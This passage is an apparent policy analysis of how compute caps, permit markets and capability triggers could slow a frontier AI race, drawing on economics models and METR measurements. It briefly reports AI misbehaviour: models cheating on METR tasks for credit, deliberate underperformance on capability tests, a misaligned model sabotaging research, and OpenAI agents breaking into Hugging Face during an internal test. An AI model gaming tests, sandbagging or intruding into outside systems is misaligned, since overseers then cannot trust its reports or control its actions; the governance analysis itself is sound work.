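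All four limits apply to each run separately, and none caps the number of runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40 percent of their peak speed, these chips could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for 20 runs of 10^27 FLOP or 20,000 runs of 10^24. Licensing could reduce the number of runs because inspectors can refuse permission, but none of the four proposals sets a total for them to enforce.

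The Washington treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, limited both the size of each battleship and the total battleship tonnage of each navy. It limited cruisers only by size, to 10,000 tons each. The naval powers soon raced to build large numbers of cruisers of almost exactly that size, and in 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their cruiser totals as well.

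A limit on training runs also depends on what counts as one run. A developer could train a model up to the limit, stop, and later continue from the same weights, so the regulator has to add up all the training that went into a model. The limit doesn't cover improvements that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts.

### The speed of a cluster

A cluster is a group of chips that can work on the same task. Miotti would limit a cluster to 10^19 FLOP/s, the speed of about 10,000 H100s, while Aguirre's limit corresponds to about 100,000. Even at peak speed, a cluster at Miotti's limit would need more than three years to complete the largest run he would allow, while one at Aguirre's would need less than four months. The lower limit gives inspectors much more time to discover an illegal run.

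Inspectors can check the limit by counting chips and cables, without finding out what the chips are computing. Miotti's limit is also close to the size of the smallest data centre that satellites reliably detect, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at about 10,000 H100s. But the limit applies whatever the chips are computing, so it restricts harmless work as much as dangerous work. A company could not connect 50,000 chips to answer customers' questions, but it could train five different models on five legal clusters.

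Scher and colleagues use computing speed to decide which chips to monitor. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at peak speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, so small unmonitored clusters would be of little use for a forbidden run unless somebody linked many of them. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by a fast enough connection or work together on a task.

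### How a company divides its compute

The AI Futures Project suggests four ways to slow American companies, none of which limits the size of a training run. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. After that, the government could set minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, or restrict the models that companies use for research, but not both. The most ambitious is a limit on risk.

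Even a complete pause would not stop all progress. Companies could still generate data for later training and find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

A company required to reserve 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research might also use those customers to get around the rule. An outside firm could buy access to a model, use it to produce training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' activity. If the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to check where the compute went, but the group would prefer government or independent auditors with extensive access inside the companies.

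The formula in Gan gives a rough estimate of the time gained. If companies normally use half their compute for capability research and the rule leaves them 5 percent, the takeoff period grows from 18 months to about 33. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute. Including that, the total is 10 percent and the period lasts about 28 months. The delay is modest partly because research speed rises only with the square root of compute in this model.

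Most of the extra time comes early, when the models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious drawback because it would rather have the time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety research.

### Which models may help with research

Under the proposed age limit, companies could not use an AI model for research until nine months after it finished training. They could still train newer models and sell access to them. In November, Amodei suggested a much shorter wait of the same kind, 60 to 90 days.

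Suppose a company finishes a model every three months and each one makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last. With a nine-month wait, its researchers use a model three generations old and work at about 30 percent of the speed they could otherwise reach. If each model improved research speed by only 10 percent, they would work at about 75 percent. The rule therefore slows research only slightly if AI does not speed it up much, so people who doubt that AI will do so might accept it. The rule would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or influence the training of its successor.

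Auditors would have to decide when a model is helping with AI research. This is harder than counting chips, because much of AI research is ordinary programming. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this, but would drop the exceptions for safety research and testing if companies abused them.

The government could instead set a fixed level of capability that no model used for research may exceed. A company might then make its models do badly on the capability tests. Auditors could try to detect this by briefly training a model on the tested tasks to see whether its scores jump. The AI Futures Project thinks a fixed level would be feasible for the United States alone only if the level were fairly high.

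Gan calculates that delaying the most advanced AI by a year would take a wait of 21 months, far longer than nine. The delay would come late, when the models in use are most dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing in that time, the chance of catastrophe would rise by about 17 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a year's delay through minimum shares of compute.

### Assessed risk

Compute and capability are only proxies for danger, so the AI Futures Project would eventually cap the danger itself, for example at 1 percent a month. The government would apply the cap using a weighted average of estimates from several assessors who have the same access to the company as an employee.

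The figure comes from an illustrative calculation in which regulation reduces the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to 40 percent. A 40 percent chance corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51. Divided evenly among three companies over 18 months, that is a little under 1 percent a month for each. If the slower development lasted 30 months, the same total would allow each company only 0.57 percent a month. For comparison, American aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

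A limit on risk would reward precautions that other limits don't. A company could stay below it by withdrawing a model that behaves suspiciously, or by using a safer design that needs ten times as much compute. But auditors can't count risk as they can count chips. Companies would press the people estimating it for low figures, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it dislikes. The assessors might also overlook dangers that build up slowly, such as rivals copying a model.

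Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a limit on risk and a delay of no more than a year. The calculation limits each company's risk to about 1.6 percent a month. Without any safety research, the final model's risk would be 57 times that limit, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all compute goes to safety, so the work would take about 17 months. That fits into the 30 months available, but if safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could keep both promises.

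With minimum shares of compute, by contrast, the regulator knows roughly how long development will be delayed, but not how much safer the result will be. Gan compared the rules in ten versions of the model with different assumptions about safety research. Minimum shares reduced the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The risk limit's effect ranged from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase, and the age limit's from a 36-point reduction to a 12-point increase. These results start from the AI Futures Project's example and are not forecasts, but they suggest that minimum shares are the better choice if nobody knows how well safety research will work.

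### A total for all developers

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published on the World Economic Forum's website in February 2026, Christoph proposes an aggregate cap. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and limit the compute that all developers together may use for them in a given period. Developers would need permits for this compute and could trade them. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than buying a permit.

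The number of permits a run needs would also depend on its risk. For a run that uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer with strong safeguards might need permits for 10^26, while a careless one might need permits for 4 × 10^26. This would give developers a financial reason to invest in safety, but the cap would no longer fix the total amount of computing. If every developer qualified for the lower rate, permits for 10^27 FLOP would cover runs totalling 2 × 10^27. The result would then depend on whether the risk weights were right, as it did when the whaling nations counted two fin whales as one blue whale.

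Christoph takes the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005, as a model. The EU handed out too many permits at first, and their price collapsed. It later tightened the cap, and covered emissions have fallen by about 47 percent, although renewable energy subsidies also contributed. Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split a large run into pieces too small to need permits.

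Bornstein and Bedi also propose tradable permits, but for a different purpose. They want to save energy and help universities and small companies compete. Their system covers the electricity that companies use to run models for customers and deliberately leaves out training, because they fear that a general cap would harm research. Each company would receive

A = O × B × C

permits, where O is the amount of computing it does, B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and C is an adjustment that is normally 1. A company that uses less power than the benchmark can sell its spare permits to one that uses more.

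This formula doesn't fix a total. If a company doubles its computing, its allowance eventually doubles too, and a company that matches the benchmark's efficiency receives permits for everything it does. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten each year, but that limits the power used per operation, not the number of operations. The system could even make catastrophe more likely, because a company that finds it expensive to serve customers has a reason to move chips to training. The AI Futures Project's 70 percent rule creates the opposite incentive.

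### Five developers and one total

Suppose a regulator issues permits for a total of 10^27 FLOP of frontier training a year and divides them equally among five developers. If the developers can't trade permits, none of them can complete a run of more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP within the year. If they can, one developer could buy all the permits and train a single model with 10^27 FLOP, five times as much. The total stays the same, but the danger has probably grown if it comes mainly from the most advanced model.

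Banning trade in permits would not fully solve this. A developer allowed to save unused permits, as companies can in most carbon markets, could carry out the same training run after five years. Two developers could also pool their permits by merging or training a model together. An aggregate cap therefore also needs a limit on the compute used to train each model. With a limit of 2 × 10^26 FLOP per model, a developer that bought every permit could train five models of that size but none larger.

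The regulator could also leave the total undivided and stop all frontier training once developers had used it up. If each of the five had a million H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, they would use up the year's 10^27 FLOP in less than six days. A developer with twice as many chips as a rival could do roughly twice as much training in that time, so all of them would want more chips. They would also have little time to test a model before continuing its training, since any pause would leave more of the total to the others. Fishing crews had the same reason to hurry when they caught a year's halibut in a few 24-hour openings.

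The comparison isn't exact, because AI companies could use their chips to serve customers for the rest of the year. Extra chips would therefore waste less money than extra fishing boats did, so companies would have even less reason not to buy them.

### Whose compute counts?

A regulator could cap all AI compute to avoid deciding which training runs are dangerous, but this would affect many companies that don't develop frontier AI. Chip factories would be a convenient place to apply such a cap, and Koopmanschap and Barten found limits on chip production in two of the eight proposals they compared.

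Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million working H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably used 20 to 30 percent of this, and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta together about 15 percent. The rest did other work, such as recommending social media content, generating images and running freely available models. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, partly because it doesn't know how Google and Meta divide their chips.

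Suppose the five developers used 40 percent of the world's AI compute and governments froze the total. The developers could still grow to two and a half times their current compute by outbidding everyone else. The cap would constrain researchers and small companies first and might not slow frontier development for some time. It would also apply to the large part of the developers' compute that serves customers.

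A cap on all chips would be a more precise limit on frontier developers if they held more of the supply. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies with 20 percent quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. They double their share in two and a half years and have about 80 percent after five. Until something like that happens, a cap aimed at the race would have to cover frontier training specifically, and somebody would have to distinguish that training from other uses of AI compute.

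### Dividing the total

If developers can trade permits freely, the way a regulator hands them out may have little effect on who uses them. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a company that does x units of computing loses x^(−k) through imperfect performance and pays ax for running its chips. Without permits, it chooses

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If permits cost b per unit, it chooses

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

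With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, the company's computing falls by half. The number of free permits it received doesn't appear in the formula, because a company that uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it. Free permits therefore make their owners richer but don't change how much computing they do.

This result assumes that companies want permits only to use the computing the permits allow. In a race, a leading developer might also buy permits to keep them from its rivals. The result also assumes that a company's actions don't affect how many permits it receives, which isn't true under several ways of sharing them out.

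Equal shares are easy to explain. In the example, each of the five developers gets 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and if a sixth joins, each gets about 1.7 × 10^26. The regulator would have to prevent a company from splitting itself in two to get two shares. Bornstein and Bedi object that equal shares would be unfair to a company like OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users. This objection is strong for permits to serve customers but weaker for permits to train new models. A more serious problem is that equal shares reduce the leader's advantage, and in some models of the race, a leader takes more risks when a rival is close behind.

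Shares based on past use would disturb the existing order less. If the five developers together used 5 × 10^27 FLOP last year, the regulator could allow each one a fifth of what it used. A developer that did 40 percent of the training would receive 4 × 10^26 FLOP, one that did 5 percent would receive 5 × 10^25, and a newcomer would receive nothing. The greatest danger is that, before the cap starts, developers who expect this year's training to determine their shares will train more, speeding up the race the cap is supposed to slow. The regulator can avoid this by basing shares on a year that ended before anyone suggested the rule.

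An auction treats newcomers and established companies alike and requires no record of past use. Christoph would spend the revenue partly on auditors and testing in countries that lack them. Bornstein and Bedi prefer free permits because companies might move abroad to avoid paying. If the cap is meant to prevent a catastrophe, such a move would be worse than lost business because the danger would continue outside the regulator's reach.

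Auctions also favour whoever values winning the race most. In Polborn's model, that player determines how much risk everyone takes. A limit on how many permits one company may own would help, as similar limits do in some fisheries. If the total were 10^27 FLOP and each company could own at most 3 × 10^26, it would take at least four companies to use the whole amount. Buying permits to keep them from rivals would be more expensive if they expired at the end of the year, but a rich company might still think a year's lead was worth the price.

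## Choosing the level that triggers the cap

After deciding what to limit and how to share it out, a regulator must still choose the level at which the cap takes effect. If every developer knew that AI became uncontrollable at a particular level, fear might keep them all below it with little enforcement. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) works out when a danger point has this effect. Barrett models countries cutting greenhouse gas emissions, but he notes that the model also fits space debris, antibiotic resistance and fish species that die out below a minimum number.

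### How a known danger point discourages free riding

Without a danger point, a country bears the whole burden of its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone, so it cuts too little. With one, a catastrophe follows if the countries' combined cuts fall short of a known total. If the others do exactly their share, a country that does less than its own brings the catastrophe on itself too. It will do its share if its loss from the catastrophe would be large enough compared with the burden of cutting.

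Doing nothing is also stable, because one country's cuts are useless if the others make none. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. The countries need a treaty to reach the better outcome, but once they have one, no country gains by leaving it.

The loss has to be very large, though, for countries to cooperate willingly. In one of Barrett's examples, twenty countries would be better off as a group preventing any catastrophe in which each would lose at least 50 units. But each country willingly does its share only if it would lose at least 420.5. Between those two figures, countries have an incentive to free ride even though they all know what level would trigger the catastrophe.

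If nobody knows where the danger point is, countries lose most of their incentive to cut back. A further cut then lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, and everyone shares that benefit, so each country again leaves the cutting to the others. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be weakens the incentive much less, because countries can weigh the average loss.

### Experiments with poker chips

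*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this theory on 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 each and up to 10 at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and each pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

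If everyone else gives 15 chips, a player who gives nothing instead of 15 saves €6 but loses €15.75. In another version, a spinning wheel picked the threshold, between 100 and 200 chips, after the game. Each chip beyond the hundredth then cut the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player on top of the usual €0.05. An expensive chip was therefore worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the player who paid €1 for it.

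| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Average number of chips given | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Talking didn't help when the threshold was uncertain. With a loss of €15, players on average proposed a group total of 166 chips and pledged about 16 each, but gave fewer than 8. When players knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged. Two of these groups still failed, and in each a single player had given far less than promised.

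In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty about the threshold is too much. If the threshold may lie anywhere within a range of R chips, an expensive chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds its price of €1 only if R is below 15.8. They compared a range narrower than this with a wider one. With a threshold between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups made sure of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. With a threshold between 140 and 160, every group suffered the loss.

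In real life a warning may arrive only after people have stopped cooperating. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 40 groups of six play a similar game over ten rounds. In some groups, players started out knowing only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, then learned a narrower range halfway through. Cooperation improved, though not reliably, when the new range was $108 to $132, but not when it was $84 to $156.

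The participants were students playing for small sums, and governments have more ways to pressure one another. But cooperation broke down almost exactly where the theory predicted, which is good evidence that the incentive matters.

### Which game does AI resemble?

AI is much closer to the uncertain version. In 2023 Miotti and Wasil proposed a compute threshold of 10^21 FLOP, while the later plan by Miotti and other colleagues would allow licensed runs of up to 10^27 FLOP. The plans have somewhat different aims, but a millionfold difference suggests that nobody knows precisely where the danger starts. The students at least knew the odds, which nobody knows for AI. There may not even be a single danger point, since some harms, such as cyberattacks, probably grow gradually with capability.

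One developer may also be enough to cause the catastrophe. In the chip game, other players could make up for a free rider by giving more. If the danger depends on the most advanced AI, restraint by four developers can't make up for a fifth that goes too far.

A regulator can still set a legal threshold that everyone can locate exactly, even if nobody knows where the danger is. Crossing it would not itself cause a catastrophe, so a penalty would have to deter countries the way fear of catastrophe does in Barrett's model. In the chip game, a €6 fine for anyone who gave fewer than 15 chips would have made free riding unprofitable, wherever the true threshold lay. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of remedy for the climate, citing the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it.

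### A safe level that rises

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms always know the safe level, which rises at speed g as safety research advances. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Above the safe level, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. If its hazard λ is the same at every point above the safe level, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

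(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

When λ is below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing, but racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

The lower cutoff is based on the firms' combined profits, which grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) if both race instead of keeping to the safe level. The firms prefer to pace only if the hazard outweighs this gain. The upper cutoff is for a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. A leader that slows down gives up all the growth from its own progress, at rate (1 − g)α, and the rival doesn't slow down in return, so the hazard must be larger to make slowing down worthwhile.

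Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2 a year, and safety advances at 0.4. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.5 percent a month. If safety advances at 0.7 instead, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.75 percent, because firms give up less by keeping to the safe level. If profits respond twice as strongly to capability, the cutoffs double, so a more lucrative technology has to be more dangerous before its developers hold back.

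A trigger is most useful between the two cutoffs, where each firm would pace if it expected the other to do the same. A public trigger might create that expectation without fines. Below the lower cutoff, a trigger needs penalties. Above the upper cutoff, it would mainly help firms stop racing once they have started.

The model also shows what can go wrong if a trigger comes late. In the first example, with a hazard of 1 percent a month, if firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, two evenly matched firms will pause willingly only if safety research can catch up within about three years and four months. If they race beyond the safe level for about two years and three months, safety research will need that long to catch up. After that point, the wait would be so long and dangerous that both firms would rather keep racing, and a trigger would need outside enforcement.

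#### Models that rivals can't see

Because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that see a rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its model. If firms have an understanding to pace, one that breaks it can race unseen throughout the lag. With safety advancing at 0.4 and a lag of six months, that firm gains a lead of 0.3 units. Its rival may then start racing too but can't close the gap.

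The firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater. In the same example, pacing still works with a lag of up to about five and a half months if the hazard is 0.55 percent a month. At 0.6 percent the longest workable lag is about 11 months, and at 1 percent it is more than five years. Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten the lag.

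This version may underestimate the problem because it assumes that a model creates no risk until the firm deploys it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test. A trigger that responds only to released models would have missed them.

### Possible triggers

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares conditions for relaxing a limit on AI. A good condition should track the danger, and everyone should be able to tell when it has been met, but these two aims usually conflict. The same conflict arises when choosing a condition for starting a limit.

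| Trigger | When the parties could read it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before a run starts | Better methods and improvements after training |
| Capability index | After testing a model | A dangerous skill that barely changes the average |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | After testing a model | Abilities that nobody tests or that a model hides |
| Automated Coder | Once AI can do all software engineering | Dangers that come earlier |
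| A serious incident | After the harm | Failures that nobody detects or survives |
| Official assessors' verdict | When the assessors agree | Dangers they overlook or play down |

Training compute is the easiest of these triggers to verify and the only one that can stop a dangerous model before it exists. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer it for this reason, and because tests can't detect ways of failing that nobody has thought of. They would use tests of general ability to adjust the threshold. For instance, if a new model matched an older one with a third of the compute, the regulator could lower a limit of 10^25 FLOP to about 3 × 10^24. They would add a large safety margin until testing improves.

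A capability index combines many tests into one score, so it automatically reflects better methods. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests so that companies can't prepare for them. But governments would still have to agree on which score is dangerous. An index can also give the same score to a model that is good at everything and one that is mediocre at most things but excellent at writing computer viruses.

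Tests of specific abilities are more relevant to the danger but harder to interpret. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that small changes to a test's wording can greatly change a model's results. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that passing a test is weaker evidence than failing it. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may still be no help. Righetti would prefer tests that would convince a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial of whether amateurs do better with the model's help.

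The Automated Coder milestone is more directly tied to the acceleration that worries many researchers. The AI Futures Project defines it as the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Companies are unlikely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer what they would do. The group warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached the milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones.

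An incident is easier to agree on as a trigger and creates pressure to act, but it can be hard to trace. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, while its competitors could continue. If an incident automatically triggered a cap on everyone, companies would also have a strong reason to hide their accidents.

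#### A treaty that waits for a verdict

Scholefield and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a conditional treaty. Countries would sign it in advance, and a compute threshold would determine which models need close oversight. An international network of government AI safety institutes would examine those models, along with the developers' security and management. If the network found the risk unacceptable, it could pause development.

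This approach has a political advantage, because a government that doubts the danger can sign believing the pause will never happen, while a more worried one gets a procedure that is ready to use. It also relies less on compute, which only determines which models assessors examine.

But the assessors would face enormous pressure. Finke warns that governments may disagree with an expert council about which risks matter or how cautious to be, and may refuse to join if its verdicts would bind them. Canada's fisheries minister set a cod limit almost twice as high as his scientists' calculations allowed, and much more money depends on AI than depended on cod.

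When the evidence is unclear, a treaty that requires proof of danger allows development to continue. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe. Their rule could stop harmless work for a long time, since the UK's AI Security Institute says that current tests can't certify a system as safe. It still seems the better default for models well above the compute threshold if the possible loss is permanent, because the assessors can allow development later.

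### When one model gets three scores

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR published time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure depended on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, getting credit without doing the task as intended.

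Suppose a treaty's cap took effect at a time horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week. Two of the three readings would trigger the cap, but under the third, developers could more than triple the time horizon before reaching it. If time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimated in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), the lowest and highest readings are about a year and a half of progress apart. METR also warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so a 40-hour trigger would be outside the range it could measure well.

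The parties could prevent a later dispute by agreeing in advance on how to score cheating. But counting it as failure makes a model that cheats more look less capable, although it may well be more dangerous, and counting it as success credits the model with tasks it may be unable to do honestly. A second trigger based on how often a model cheats might work better than combining capability and cheating in one score.

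Companies might also train their models to do badly on the tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this. If so, measurement problems like METR's may be harder to solve than deliberate deception.

### Thresholds that companies set themselves

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, promised to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The models of racing would predict this, because a threshold that binds only one company puts it at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals are close, which is also when the race is most dangerous. Anthropic did delay training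 its next model in November, but it made that decision at the time, not because a threshold set in advance required it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades models by how much harm they could do. In the 2025 edition, a model at the Critical level for cyberattacks can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. That edition required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

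On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing it. Only a small group of testers got access to the full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

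The threshold changed OpenAI's behavior and may have prevented serious misuse. But it limited who could use the ability and did not stop the company from creating it. OpenAI also chose the threshold, judged whether the model had reached it and decided that the safeguards were good enough. Under a common trigger, someone other than the developer would have to make at least the last two decisions.

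### The rush before a trigger

People who see a restriction coming often act before it applies. American law restricts logging where the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker lives, and the bird nests in old pines. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina and found that landowners near existing colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, before the birds could move in.

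Announcing a limit in advance doesn't always cause a rush before it takes effect. In 1990 the United States announced limits on sulphur pollution from power stations that would start in 1995. Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf (2014), in *Should We Be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, found that coal prices fell before the limits started but found little evidence that power stations polluted more. Long-term contracts and other rules restricted what the power stations could do.

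AI developers have more freedom to respond. In Gan's calibration, they use half their compute for capability research, so they could still speed up by serving fewer customers.

Whether developers would rush before the cap takes effect depends on the kind of cap. Suppose it fixes each developer's share of a total based on its training in the previous year. If one of five equal developers doubles its training, its share rises from a fifth to a third, but if all five do, their shares stay the same and the trigger arrives sooner. Basing shares on an earlier year would remove this reason to rush. A ceiling on capability creates a weaker reason to rush, because rivals may catch up with whoever reaches it first.

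The form of the cap also affects which developers want it to start early. A leading developer would want a cap that freezes shares to begin while it is ahead, but would want to delay a ceiling that lets others catch up. Its rivals would want the opposite. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the conditions for relaxing a limit, whatever those conditions are meant to achieve. They would probably work as hard to trigger or delay a limit.

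In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms below the safe level race towards it at full speed, which does no harm because the danger begins only above that level. A leader already above it may also race for a while before pausing, to keep more of its advantage. If a regulator sets the trigger too high, firms race into the dangerous range before the cap applies.

A limit that tightens in steps, as the halibut rule does when the stock shrinks, would give developers less to gain from getting past any single threshold. The government could begin by requiring them to use a small share of their compute for safety research, then raise that share at several levels of capability. But no single threshold would then stand out for developers to coordinate on, and they would have a new measurement to dispute at every step.

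## Whether a triggered cap could take hold in time

Even with a well-chosen trigger, developers go on improving their models between the day one of them reaches the level and the day they all stop. That delay has five stages:

1. A model reaches the level, often inside a company and before release.
2. Somebody measures it.
3. The result reaches the parties to the cap, who have to agree that it counts.
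4. A government or treaty body gives the order.
5. The developers stop the work.

Suppose a model reaches the trigger level a month before anyone tests it. Assessors take three months to measure it and report, the parties argue about the result for three and a half months, and issuing the order and shutting down development take another two weeks. The cap then takes hold eight months after the model reached the trigger level.

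### The overshoot formula

If a measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, it grows during the delay by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time).

The usual measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI models can complete. If it doubles every four months, it grows fourfold during an eight-month delay. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. At that rate, the time horizon would grow nearly sevenfold over the same delay.

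The trigger has to stand below the danger level by the same factor:

trigger = danger level / 2^(delay / doubling time).

Suppose experts believed that AI became too dangerous once it could do tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a working month. With an eight-month delay, the trigger would have to be 40 hours if the horizon doubles every four months, or 24 hours if it doubles every 89 days. If the parties agreed in advance on a reading that would start the cap automatically, they would save the three and a half months of argument, and the trigger could be 73 hours with a four-month doubling time.

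The trigger needs a further margin for measurement error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. To allow for that error, the 40-hour trigger would have to drop to about 17 hours and the 24-hour trigger to about 10. METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That is above the 10-hour trigger, so on the more cautious assumptions this hypothetical cap should have started then.

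The formula assumes steady growth, which is doubtful when AI is increasingly speeding up its own development. If the doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through the delay, task length would double three times instead of twice, growing eightfold rather than fourfold.

Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each multiple of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens comparisons with 2023 models but matters less for a trigger set at 24 or 40 hours.

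### What the growth rates measure

Several groups have estimated that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every four months. Anthropic gave that figure in June 2026. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, using a stricter version of METR's measure that requires models to complete tasks 80 percent of the time. Recent models also exceeded the earlier trend on the institute's own cyberattack tasks.

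A computer can check the answers to most of these tasks. In November METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

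The right doubling time for the formula therefore depends on which danger the cap is meant to prevent. Computers can check whether a hack worked, so the fast rates probably apply to hacking. If the main concern is AI that runs its own research, a trigger based on coding tasks might start the cap earlier than necessary.

The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by points instead of doubling. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At these rates, the best score would rise by 9 to 11 points during an eight-month delay. That is more than half the gap between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored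 167 in September 2026.

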